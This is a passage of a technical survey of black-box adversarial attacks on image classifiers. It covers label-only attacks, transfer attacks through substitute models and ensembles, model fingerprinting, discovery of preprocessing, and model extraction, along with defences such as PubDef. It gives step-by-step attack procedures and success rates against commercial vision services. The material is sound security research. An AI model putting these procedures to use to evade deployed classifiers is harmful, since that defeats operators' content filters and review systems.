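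### Answering "unknown" near the boundary

Chen and colleagues suggested that decision-based attacks might work less well if a classifier answered "unknown" whenever its confidence was low, but they did not test this. The "unknown" inputs would form a strip between the classes, with a boundary on each side.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the original image was at (0, 0) and the label changed where the first coordinate reached 1. Suppose the classifier now returns "unknown" when the first coordinate is between 0.8 and 1.2. An attacker who needs a definite wrong label can treat "unknown" as a failure and run HopSkipJump on the far side of the strip. The attack still works, but the nearest successful image is at a distance of 1.2 instead of 1, so the perturbation has to be 20% larger.

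An attacker who only wants to avoid the correct label benefits from the change, because the label "unknown" is enough and begins at a distance of 0.8. This goal is realistic, since avoiding the correct label was enough in most of the Clarifai brand examples, where the model stopped finding a logo.

The third answer also reveals when an image is near the boundary. Three equally likely answers carry about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), compared with one bit for two. If the strip around the boundary where the model gives this answer is wider, attackers who need a definite label must make larger perturbations, but more honest users are also left without a label. If confidence rises steeply beyond the boundary, even a strict confidence threshold produces only a narrow strip, which limits the benefit.

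### A decision the sender never sees

A photo-sharing site might use a classifier to select some uploads for human review, without telling users which ones, and keep the selected photographs online during the review. The classifier's decision has an effect, but the uploader gets no indication of what it was.

The Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Square Attack cannot work here, because the attacker cannot tell whether a change has helped. But hiding the message is not enough if selected photographs disappear from the site. The attacker can then check whether a photograph is still there, which gives the yes-or-no answer that a decision-based attack needs.

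If each consequence took a day to appear, an attacker sending one image at a time would need about 19 months to make RayS's average of 574 queries. An attacker using HopSkipJump would be delayed less, because they could send all the probes in a batch at once and wait one day for the results.

An attacker who learns nothing from querying the model can still use transfer attacks, or the frequency-manipulation attack that needs no other model. Transfer attacks may be only slightly less effective without query results. *TransferBench*, which tested attacks that combine several substitute models, found that refining these attacks with queries brought little or no benefit.

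The success rate then depends on the substitute, the method and the target's training. In one set of CIFAR-10 results on the BlackboxBench leaderboard, a simple iterative attack made on a VGG-19 fooled a ResNet-50 on 49% of images, and the best method fooled it on 91%. Against an adversarially trained network, the same two methods succeeded on 4% and 5%.

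## Attacks through a substitute model, and why architecture matters

A transfer attack computes its gradients on a substitute model, so withholding the target's scores and gradients does not hinder it. Hiding the target's architecture may hinder it, because a perturbation made on one network fools some networks far more often than others.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker can train the substitute using only the target's labels. They had the target label a small set of images and trained a substitute on those labels. They then altered each image in the direction that most changed the substitute's output, had the target label the new images, and retrained. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The resulting adversarial examples fooled models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon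 and Google 84%, 96% and 89% of the time. These were easier targets than the vision services companies sell ready-made. *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019) points out that customers train the Google service on their own data.

Yanpei Liu and colleagues (2017) extended the work to ImageNet networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. Their untargeted examples transferred easily, but targeted ones almost never produced the chosen label on another network. They also introduced the ensemble attack, which perturbs an image against several substitutes at once.

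### Making the example

Many attackers can now download a substitute instead of training one. The attack then has three steps:

1. **Choose a substitute** that sorts images into the same classes as the target, or similar ones.
2. **Attack it with gradients.** Move every pixel value a small step in whichever direction raises the substitute's error, and repeat, keeping the total change within the limit.
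3. **Send the result** to the target as an ordinary image file.

This basic procedure is called I-FGSM because it repeats the fast gradient sign method. It nearly always fools the substitute, but the perturbation often depends on quirks that other networks lack. Newer attacks are designed to avoid this. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also follows a running total of earlier gradients. MEF looks for a region where the substitute's error stays high even if the image changes a little. OPS combines gradients from many randomly altered versions of the image.

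The table gives results from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, which tested more than a hundred attacks under the same settings. The attacks used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a ResNet-50 as the substitute, and changed each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255. Swin and ViT are vision transformers, and the other networks are convolutional.

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT |
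|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 88.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

With I-FGSM, hiding the architecture seems to give strong protection, since the attack's success rate drops from 99.6% on the substitute to 7.5% on ViT. With OPS, the drop is only nine percentage points. The newer attacks need many more gradient computations, but the attacker runs these on their own computer, where the target's owner cannot limit them.

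The targets also differ in how easy they are to fool. TGR, an attack designed for transformers, used ViT as its substitute and fooled Swin on 75.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 57.9%. It fooled VGG-16 most often, at 80.3%, although VGG-16 is a convolutional network.

### Why a perturbation carries over

A perturbation can transfer even if its direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest path to the target's decision boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and a photograph lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from it. If the cosine between the perturbation and the shortest path is c, the perturbation needs a length of 0.5/c to reach the boundary. Changing all 150,528 values by 16 levels gives an ℓ2 length of 24.3, so a cosine of about 0.02 is enough. A random direction typically has a cosine of 0.0026, so a perturbation of the same length would cover only about an eighth of the distance. With a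 limit of 4 levels, the cosine would have to be about 0.08. The benchmark's large limit therefore helps to explain its high success rates.

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why a substitute's direction is so much better than a random one.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that an adversarial perturbation lines up with a model's weights, and that models trained on the same task learn similar weights. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) compared perturbations made for CIFAR-10 images with 24 public networks and 11 attack methods. Among networks that had undergone ℓ∞ adversarial training, the average cosine between two perturbations was 0.23, whereas random directions in images of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The average includes pairs made on the same network with different methods, which probably raises it. Perturbations made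 on ordinarily trained networks were less similar.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found evidence in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) that the alignment is weak. When they averaged the gradients of up to 30 ImageNet networks, the gradients increasingly cancelled out and the attack stalled. They suspect that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks point in nearly random directions. Both findings are compatible with the calculation above, in which a very small cosine is enough.

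In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that networks rely on patterns that predict the right class but mean nothing to people. They slightly perturbed training images towards other classes and relabelled them as those classes, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified normal photographs far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns useful for recognising real objects, and separately trained networks are likely to learn the same patterns.

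Attacks on a substitute's internal features have had mixed results. BFA, which tries to suppress features specific to the substitute and strengthen those shared with other networks, fooled Swin on 82.3% of images. FIA, an earlier attack on internal features, fooled it on 33.1%, only five percentage points more than MI-FGSM.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured the distances between different models' decision boundaries and found that they were small in many directions, including directions unrelated to any attack. A perturbation that goes slightly past the substitute's boundary is therefore likely to cross the target's too. But they also constructed a task on which adversarial examples did not transfer, so training two models on the same task does not guarantee transfer.

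These explanations overlap, because networks that use the same features often have similar gradients and boundaries. None requires the two networks to have the same architecture, although a shared architecture probably makes them more likely to learn the same features.

### Choosing the substitute

A success rate at one fixed limit does not show how much larger the perturbation is than it needs to be. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, therefore measured how far an image must move in the substitute's chosen direction before the target's label changes. They compared this distance with those of two other attacks on the same target:

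score = (label-only distance − transfer distance) / (label-only distance − gradient distance)

A transfer attack scores 1 if it does as well as a gradient attack on the target itself, and 0 if it does only as well as the best of three label-only attacks, each with 2,000 queries. Suppose the best label-only attack needs a typical change of 10 brightness levels and the gradient attack needs 0.2. A transfer attack that needs 5 levels then scores 0.51, and one that needs 12 scores −0.20.

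The researchers used 48 ImageNet networks and 100 photographs. The table gives scores for DI, an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation.

| Substitutes | Score |
|---|---|
| One from the target's own family, for MobileNetV2 or RexNet | about 0.7 |
| Three from other families, chosen for each photograph | 0.64 |
| Three from other families, chosen at random | 0.43 |
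| One from another family, chosen for each photograph | 0.40 |
| One from another family, chosen at random | −0.16 |

An attacker who picks a single substitute at random from another family does worse on average than one who runs a label-only attack. For one photograph, the best substitute gave a typical change of 5.6 levels, a random one 35.9, and the worst 87.8, which made the image unrecognisable.

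Architecture is an imperfect guide to choosing the best substitute model. ConViT perturbations transferred exceptionally well to Twins, although the two have very different designs. EfficientNet-B0 was a better substitute for the large MixNet than for the medium one. The best substitute also varied by photograph, and the network that was best overall was best for only about 60% of photographs.

An attacker can choose a substitute well without learning anything about the target. Maho and colleagues made a perturbation on each candidate network and tested it on the other candidates. Picking the perturbation that fooled them with the smallest change scored 0.38, and the selection required no queries to the target. They also estimated which candidate most resembled the target by comparing labels on 200 ordinary photographs. This scored 0.18 on its own and 0.40 when combined with the first method,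 so information about the target added very little when no substitute from its family was available. The scores assume that the attacker knows exactly how far to move the image, but finding that distance takes a few more queries in practice.

How a network was trained can matter as much as its architecture. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks across 181 models, some with defences such as adversarial training. Attacks worked better when the substitute and target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended targets, undefended substitutes reduced accuracy by 49 percentage points more than the best defended substitute on CIFAR-10, and by 25 points more on ImageNet. Against defended targets, even the weakest defended substitute did better than undefended ones, but only by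 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 points on ImageNet.

A defender may therefore benefit from not disclosing whether a model has a defence. For the same reason, tests that use only undefended substitutes can make a defended model look safer than it is. Fenaux and colleagues found that such tests underestimated the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, studied 36 convolutional networks and transformers and concluded instead that adversarial training makes a network a better substitute in general. The two studies used different models and attacks, and it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

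### When the training data is secret too

The networks in these tests were mostly trained on the same public images as their substitutes. A commercial service may use private images, a different list of classes and an architecture that nobody outside the company has seen.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. For each of two tasks, the researchers made 36,000 adversarial examples using 180 combinations of substitute model, training method and attack. For object recognition, they trained the substitutes on ten ImageNet classes with about 500 pictures per class, though some had been pretrained on all of ImageNet.

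The table gives average results for ResNet substitutes. An example counted as misclassified if the service no longer returned a label that fitted the object. It counted as a match if the service returned the same wrong class as the substitute.

| Service | Misclassified | Matched the substitute's wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
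| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These rates are much lower than those between public ImageNet networks. They may also include pictures that the services would have misclassified without the attack. Mao and colleagues had to match each service's labels to the classes by hand, and warn against using the results to rank the services.

None of the three substitute architectures (ResNet, VGG and Inception) was best overall. Using a ResNet with 34 or 50 layers instead of 18 changed the average misclassification rate by only 0.2 percentage points. The choice of attack mattered more. The single-step fast gradient sign method raised the rate by about seven percentage points compared with a baseline attack, while its iterative version hardly helped, probably because it fitted the substitute too closely.

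The low rates partly reflect small substitutes and early attacks, so they do not show that a private model is safe from transfer. Liu and colleagues later used a group of CLIP networks, which learn to match pictures with captions, to attack commercial models that describe images. Their targeted attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o, without inside information about the model. They counted an attack as successful if the model's description mentioned the object they had chosen. Broad training on captioned pictures may have made these substitutes more similar to the target than networks trained only on ImageNet.

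### Targeted transfer

Targeted transfer is harder than untargeted transfer, because the perturbation has to lead to the same wrong class on both networks.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* tested an attack called Logit, which raises the chosen class's logit on a ResNet-50. The attack produced the chosen label for 22.8% of images on VGG-16, 10.5% on Swin and 2.4% on ViT. L2T, which learns which image transformations to apply at each step, did much better. The table compares its targeted version, which had 300 steps, with its untargeted version, which had ten.

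| Target network | L2T, untargeted | L2T, targeted |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.1% | 80.5% |
| Swin | 86.4% | 84.3% |
| ViT | 63.2% | 41.5% |

The finding that targeted examples almost never transfer is therefore out of date for undefended ImageNet networks. But every targeted attack in the benchmark except OPS succeeded on at most 0.3% of images against an adversarially trained network. OPS succeeded on 45.2%, but this result needs confirmation because OPS succeeded on only 19.7% against the undefended VGG-16.

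### Attacking several substitutes at once

An attacker who does not know the target's architecture can attack several different ones together. The ensemble attack looks for a perturbation that lowers the average error in reaching the chosen class, or raises the average error in an untargeted attack:

average error = (1/T) × Σ L(f_i(x), y)

Here T is the number of substitutes, f_i is one of them, L is the error, x is the altered image and y is the class. A change that exploits a quirk of one substitute has little effect on the average, so the attack favours changes that work on many substitutes.

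With MI-FGSM, replacing the single ResNet-50 with four convolutional networks raised untargeted success from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin. The ensemble contained no transformers, so the attacker did not need to guess the target's general type. Targeted attacks using simple averaging succeeded on fewer than 1% of images on both ViT and Swin, while MBA, which samples many variants of the substitute's weights, reached 14.8% on ViT and 52.3% on Swin.

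Liu and colleagues attacked up to 64 networks at once, with a limit of 8 brightness levels. They tested the targeted examples on networks outside the ensemble, including Swin and ConvNeXt, and found that success followed a simple rule:

success rate = α log T + C

The constants α and C depend on the target and other conditions. Under this rule, each doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If going from one substitute to two adds 8 points, going from 32 to 64 also adds 8. The rule can hold only over a limited range, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

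The researchers also proved that the gap in average error between the ensemble's best perturbation and the best one for all possible networks shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The proof assumes that the substitutes are a random, independent sample of those networks, and the researchers acknowledge that public ImageNet models are not, because the models share training data. In large ensembles, plain averaging made the gradients cancel out, so the attack also needed a method that encourages gradients to point in similar directions.

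A few good substitutes can be better than many random ones. Against one small transformer, three substitutes selected by Maho and colleagues' method scored 0.56, while 20 random ones scored 0.47. An attacker who sees the target's output scores can also use them to adjust each substitute's weight. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), this raised the success rate of targeted attacks on one network from about 18% on the first query, with equal weights, to 96% within 50 queries.

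Hiding a model's architecture protects it much less when the attacker uses an ensemble of substitutes. In Maho and colleagues' test, three well-chosen substitutes from other families scored almost as well as a single substitute from the target's own family did in the most favourable cases.

### Training against public substitutes

A defender can download the same public models as the attacker and train the target to resist perturbations made on them. Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues introduced, adds to the training data adversarial examples made on several other networks whose weights stay fixed. A network trained only on its own adversarial examples may learn to mask its gradients, which does not help against examples made on other networks.

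Ensemble adversarial training is a weaker defence against large ensembles of substitute models. Liu and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks, including one trained this way, and raised their targeted success rate on these networks by more than 20% by adding ordinary substitutes to the ensemble.

PubDef trains a classifier only against transfer attacks from public models. Sitawarin and colleagues grouped these models by training method, which mattered more to the defence than architecture did. They chose one model from each of the three or four groups, used a basic gradient attack on the chosen models to make perturbations, and trained the target on these. They then tested the target against 264 attacks, each pairing one of 24 public models with one of 11 attack methods. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and then accuracy under the most successful of these attacks.

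| Images | No defence | Best adversarially trained model | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

On ImageNet, PubDef lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two points, while adversarial training lowered it by more than 17. PubDef also resisted attacks that were not used in its training, with accuracy only 1.7 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 points lower on ImageNet than against the attacks that were. The strongest attack on the ImageNet model, a ResNet-50, used another ResNet-50 as its substitute, so a shared architecture may still have helped the attacker.

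The results depend on three assumptions about the attacker:

- **They use public models only.** Someone who trains a private substitute, perhaps on the target's own labels as Papernot and colleagues did, might get past the defence.
- **They cannot see the weights.** A gradient attack on PubDef itself reduced its accuracy to 0%.
- **They cannot send many queries.** On CIFAR-10, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.8% with 1,000 queries. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each input raised this to 75.6%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 92.6%.

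Sitawarin and colleagues also tried ensembles of four public models, which did no better than the best single model. They used far fewer substitutes than Liu and colleagues, who used 64, and left more advanced ensemble attacks to future work. PubDef is best suited to a service that already keeps its weights secret and limits queries, because transfer from public models is then the easiest attack left.

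### Guiding a label-only attack

A perturbation that fails to transfer can still show a label-only attack where to search. Brunner and colleagues used this idea to improve the Boundary Attack, which normally chooses its sideways steps at random. They computed a substitute's gradient near the current image, kept the part that runs sideways and mixed it with the random step:

new step = (1 − w) × random step + w × substitute's gradient

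They generally found that a weight w of 0.5 or less worked well. If the substitute is a poor match, the random part keeps the search going, so the attack slows down instead of failing.

In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, guiding the attack with the substitute raised the success rate after 15,000 queries from 33% to 38%. Drawing the random steps from smooth patterns helped much more, raising it to 57%. When the attack already used smooth patterns and concentrated its changes where the two pictures differed most, adding the substitute raised success from 80% to 85%. An ordinary transfer attack succeeded on only 9% of images in the same test, so the substitute was too weak to use alone but still slightly useful as a guide.

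Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, made the substitute central to the search. Their untargeted attack, SQBA, works as follows:

1. Use the substitute's gradient to choose a starting direction, then find the target's boundary by binary search.
2. Compute several of the substitute's gradients at points between the photograph and an adversarial example made on the substitute. Try a step along each and keep the one that leads closest to the photograph while the label stays wrong.
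3. Return to the boundary by binary search and repeat.
4. When the steps become very short, switch to HopSkipJump's method of estimating a direction from random probes.

The substitute thus helps most early on, when HopSkipJump would be using queries for its first estimates. The table compares SQBA, using the better of two substitutes, with the best of four rivals at each query budget: the Boundary Attack, Brunner and colleagues' version of it, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT. An attack succeeded if the perturbation's ℓ2 length was at most 10% of the image's.

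| Target | SQBA, 100 queries | Best rival | SQBA, 250 queries | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 38.4% | 8.5% | 52.1% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | 72.0% | 26.8% | 83.6% | 32.0% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-b3 | 33.8% | 5.5% | 38.2% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 65.5% | 11.4% | 69.2% | 13.6% |

Park and colleagues say SQBA succeeds about five times as often as its rivals at these budgets. That is roughly right for three of the targets, but on MobileNet-V2 the ratio was only about 2.7. The advantage also shrinks as the budget grows. With 1,000 queries against VGG-16, SQBA succeeded on 80.9% of images and HopSkipJump on 40.8%.

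The comparison does not include RayS or the later DPAttack, which need no substitute model and far fewer queries than the attacks SQBA was tested against. Their published tests used a different network and a different kind of limit, so it is unclear whether SQBA would beat them, but their results suggest that much of SQBA's advantage came from which attacks were chosen for the comparison.

Adversarial training removed most of the benefit of a substitute. With 1,000 queries against an adversarially trained ResNet-18, SQBA succeeded on 22.5% of images and HopSkipJump on 22.1%. The substitute in that test was an ordinary GoogLeNet, and Fenaux and colleagues' results suggest that a defended one might have worked better.

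### When the substitute is the target

The most useful substitute is an exact copy of the target. Maho and colleagues report that a gradient attack needed a typical change of 0.19 brightness levels to fool a small version of CoaT-Lite, a public ImageNet network, on half of their photographs. The label-only attacks needed 9.7, about 50 times as much.

That protection disappears if the attacker finds out that a service runs this network unmodified, because they can then make the smaller change without querying the service. The benefit of hiding outputs therefore depends on how well the service hides which model it runs.

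## Whether a model's identity and preprocessing can stay hidden

Model fingerprinting means using a service's answers to chosen inputs to work out which known model it runs. An attacker can do it with ordinary photographs, because networks with similar accuracy make different mistakes. Each label the service returns rules out every candidate network that would have given a different label.

Earlier methods for identifying a hidden model mostly sent it adversarial examples that lay close to a candidate model's decision boundary. *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) showed that unaltered photographs work at least as well and are harder for a defender to filter out, because they look like any other customer's pictures.

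### Eliminating candidates

Suppose a service runs one of four public networks, and the attacker has downloaded all four. The attacker runs three photographs through each network on their own computer and notes the labels.

| Photograph | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | fire engine | fire engine | fire engine | fire engine |
| Wolf | wolf | wolf | husky | husky |
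| Teapot | teapot | jug | teapot | coffee pot |

The fire engine photograph is useless because all four networks recognise it. The wolf always leaves two candidates. The teapot leaves two if the service answers "teapot" and one otherwise. If all four networks are equally likely, the teapot leaves 1.5 candidates on average, so the attacker sends it first. If the service answers "jug", it is running network B. If it answers "teapot", the attacker sends the wolf to distinguish A from C. The attacker needs 1.5 queries on average to identify the network.

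Suppose the service returns its top two labels. For the fire engine, the second label might be "tow truck" from A, "ambulance" from B, "minibus" from C and "dustcart" from D. One query with this photograph now identifies the network, which the first label alone could not do. Training pushes networks towards the same correct first label but does little to fix the order of the others, so the lower-ranked labels vary a great deal between networks.

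### Results on public networks

Maho and colleagues tested whether an attacker who sees labels but no scores can identify a model. They used 35 public ImageNet networks and 1,046 variants of them. They made the variants by compressing the input images, storing the weights less precisely, removing some weights, retraining the network slightly or applying randomised smoothing, which adds noise to several copies of an image and combines the resulting labels. Every variant kept at least 85% of the original's accuracy.

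An attacker who had a copy of every possible network, variants included, needed at most five queries to identify the one in use. Singling out one of 1,081 networks in five queries requires each answer to eliminate about three-quarters of the remaining candidates, which is possible because different networks can give a difficult photograph many different labels. When the service returned its top five labels, a single photograph identified 90% of the families, where a family is an original network and its variants. Returning only the top label therefore adds at most four queries for this attacker.

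A few variants of the same network gave identical labels on every available photograph, so the attacker could not tell them apart. This never happened with variants of two different networks.

Elimination breaks down when the service runs a variant that the attacker has never seen. If compression changes a single label, that label may rule out the correct candidate. Maho and colleagues therefore compared the pattern of right and wrong answers over many photographs, using a distance based on mutual information:

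distance = 1 − I / min(H₁, H₂)

Here I measures how much can be learned about one network's pattern of right and wrong answers from the other's, and H₁ and H₂ measure how varied each pattern is. Suppose a candidate and the service each get 50 of 100 photographs wrong. The distance is 0.47 if they are both right or both wrong on 90 of the photographs, and 1 if they match on 50, as unrelated patterns would on average.

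The table gives success rates against unseen variants when the service returned only the top label. In the middle column, the attacker already suspected the right network and tried to confirm it, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the last column, the attacker did not suspect any particular network and had to choose one of 30 original networks or decline to answer.

| Queries | Confirmed a correct suspicion | Named the original network |
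|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83.4% | 66.7% |
| 100 | 91.1% | 81.3% |
| 500 | 98.7% | 91.8% |

Naming a network takes more queries because there are more ways to be wrong. An attacker who tested 34 wrong candidates, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would get 1.7 false alarms on average. Maho and colleagues set a stricter threshold, and beyond about 300 queries their method made no wrong identifications; when it failed, it returned no answer. When they dropped the threshold and always chose the closest candidate, the choice was right 92.8% of the time after 100 queries.

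Guessing in this way is usually practical for an attacker because testing a guess takes only one query. The attacker can make an adversarial example on the suspected network and send it to the service to test directly whether the network is a useful substitute.

With 100 queries, an attacker could confirm a correct suspicion 79.4% of the time using photographs picked at random, and 95.2% of the time using those on which the known networks disagreed most. Seeing the top five labels made identification less reliable here, because the method had to estimate more frequencies from the same number of answers, but an attacker can ignore the extra labels.

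None of the modifications hid a network well. Randomised smoothing was the most effective, but the detection rate stayed above 85% for every type of variant.

### How far to trust a match

*Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) supports the basic idea with a test for owners who suspect that someone has stolen their model. The owner collects images that their own model gets wrong, sends them to the suspect model, and checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. On two standard collections of stolen and unrelated models, this test did about as well as the best of the much more complicated methods.

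Godinot and colleagues cautiously concluded from this that the collections were too easy. They also point out that fingerprinting has no theoretical guarantee about false alarms. *FIT-Print* (2025) deals with a related weakness, that people can use fingerprints to claim other people's models.

Research on other kinds of AI gives mixed evidence. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) reports a method that could tell, with 91% accuracy, which image generator had made a picture. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a fingerprint for language-model services that worked perfectly during development but recognised only half of the related pairs in a fresh test. Maho and colleagues' figures may likewise be too optimistic for networks and modifications unlike those they tried.

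### Public and private models

Maho and colleagues assume that the defender lacks the data, expertise or computing power to train an accurate network from scratch. They say that an attacker can neither confirm nor identify a network trained from scratch, because fingerprinting can only recognise a network that the attacker already has.

A company that runs a public network, even a lightly modified one, should expect an attacker to identify it within a few hundred queries. If the company trained its own network, nobody can download the weights, so a fingerprinting attack can at best show that no known network matches. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if everything except a secret key is public, which is a reason not to rely on keeping the name of a public network secret.

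Companies that retrain a public network to recognise their own classes fall between these groups. All the variants that Maho and colleagues tested still sorted images into ImageNet's thousand classes, so the results do not show how well the method would recognise a network whose classes have changed. The method also needs mistakes to compare, so it cannot handle a classifier that is almost always right, as Maho and colleagues acknowledge. This limitation could protect a service with a very simple task.

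### Why unknown resizing wastes queries

Even a private network usually uses standard preprocessing. Customers upload photographs of many sizes, and the service crops or shrinks them to the size its network requires. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that label-only attacks are much less effective when the attacker does not know about these steps.

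The simplest way to shrink an image is nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps some pixels and discards the others. Shrinking a photograph from 1024 × 1024 to 224 × 224 pixels keeps 50,176 of 1,048,576 pixels, about one in 21. Because every HopSkipJump probe changes all the pixels, the estimated direction includes random changes to about a million pixels that resizing discards. These changes don't affect the label but add to the perturbation. The attack would need about 21 times as many probes to estimate the direction as accurately as it could on the small image.

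Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 5,000 queries per photograph. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distance that untargeted HopSkipJump reached. Bilinear resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted average of 4 old ones, and bicubic resizing uses 16.

| Preprocessing | Unknown to the attacker | Known to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Cropping from 256 × 256 to 224 × 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
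| Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1024 × 1024 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bicubic resizing from 1024 × 1024 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear resizing from 1024 × 1024 | 25.5 | 6.0 |

If an attack spreads its changes evenly over the large image, the whole perturbation is 1024/224 = 4.57 times as long as the part that reaches the classifier. This explains the figure of 16.5, since 3.6 × 4.57 = 16.5.

An attacker who knows the resizing method can avoid this waste by shrinking the photograph first and attacking the 224 × 224 version, which the service's resizer leaves unchanged. The attacker then returns to the full-size photograph and alters only the pixels that the resizer uses. With bilinear resizing, the attacker has to change up to four pixels in the photograph to control one in the smaller version, which can double the ℓ2 distance. This is why the distance stays at 6.0 even when the attacker knows the method.

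The fall from 16.5 to 3.7 overstates how much less visible the noise became. On a 1024 × 1024 image, a distance of 16.5 corresponds to a typical change of 2.4 brightness levels out of 255, the same as a distance of 3.6 on a 224 × 224 image. Knowing about the resizing therefore let the attacker leave about 95% of the pixels unchanged, but the noise at each remaining pixel was about as strong as before.

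Knowing the preprocessing also helps an attacker less when a service combines several steps. Sitawarin and colleagues tested a targeted attack, QEBA, on a service that shrank, cropped and JPEG-compressed the image. The mean distance was 283 when the attack ignored these steps and 154 when it took them into account. These distances correspond to typical changes of about 41 and 22 levels, compared with about 13 for the same attack without preprocessing. Ordinary preprocessing can thus make an attack harder even when the attacker knows what it is.

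### Testing a guess about preprocessing

An attacker can discover the preprocessing from labels alone by making a guess and checking it:

1. Find two images that receive different labels although they differ in only one pixel value, by a single brightness level. Repeated binary search between two ordinary pictures takes about 40 queries.
2. Guess a method, and alter both images in ways that this method would erase. If the guess is nearest-neighbour resizing to 224 × 224, for example, alter only the pixels that it would discard.
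3. Send both altered images to the service and see whether either label changes.

If the guess is right, the network receives the same input as before, so neither label can change. If it is wrong, some of the alterations reach the network. The two images lie very close to the decision boundary, on opposite sides, so even a small alteration will probably push one of them across.

A wrong guess can pass a test by luck, so the attacker repeats the test with new alterations. If a wrong guess passes half the time, seven tests reduce the chance of accepting it to 1 in 128.

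Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on ImageNet classifiers hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where they could check most of the answers against published settings. They sampled ten models for each experiment.

| What the attacker has to find | Mean number of queries |
|---|---|
| Resizing, from a list of common settings | 48.7 |
| Size of a central crop | 52.0 |
| JPEG quality, from 50 to 100 | 70.0 |
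| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |

The last figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 543, because the attacker had to work through a long list of sizes. Finding the crop takes few queries because the attacker can use binary search. If the attacker alters only the border outside the guessed crop, the labels stay the same whenever the guess is too large, so the attacker learns from each answer whether to guess smaller or larger.

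The attacker pays this cost only once per service. Spread over 100 photographs, even 632 queries add only about six to each attack.

The method uses no information about the network itself, so training a private model does not prevent it. It requires the true preprocessing to be on the attacker's list and relies on the service returning the same label each time for the same image. If the service cropped every upload at a random position, labels near the boundary would change even when the guess was right, and the attacker would need many more queries to tell a right guess from a wrong one.

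### Copying a model that nobody can identify

An attacker who cannot identify a network can still use its answers to build a copy, which is called model extraction or model stealing. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) counts 97 papers that introduce methods for copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them for image classifiers. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) distinguishes copying a model to steal it from copying it as reconnaissance for later attacks, such as adversarial examples. An imperfect copy can be good enough for reconnaissance.

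The usual approach, which Papernot and colleagues used, is to train a new network on the service's labels. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) tested this in *Attackers Can Do Better*, using only labels. Their target was a ResNet-34 that they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 to 93.6% accuracy. The copy was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows how often the copy and the target gave the same label to new CIFAR-10 images.

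| Images that the attacker sent | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own training images | 82.5% | 88.5% | 93.4% |
| CINIC-10, a collection with the same ten classes | 71.5% | 82.2% | 89.6% |
| Computer-generated images | 66.3% | 69.5% | 77.3% |

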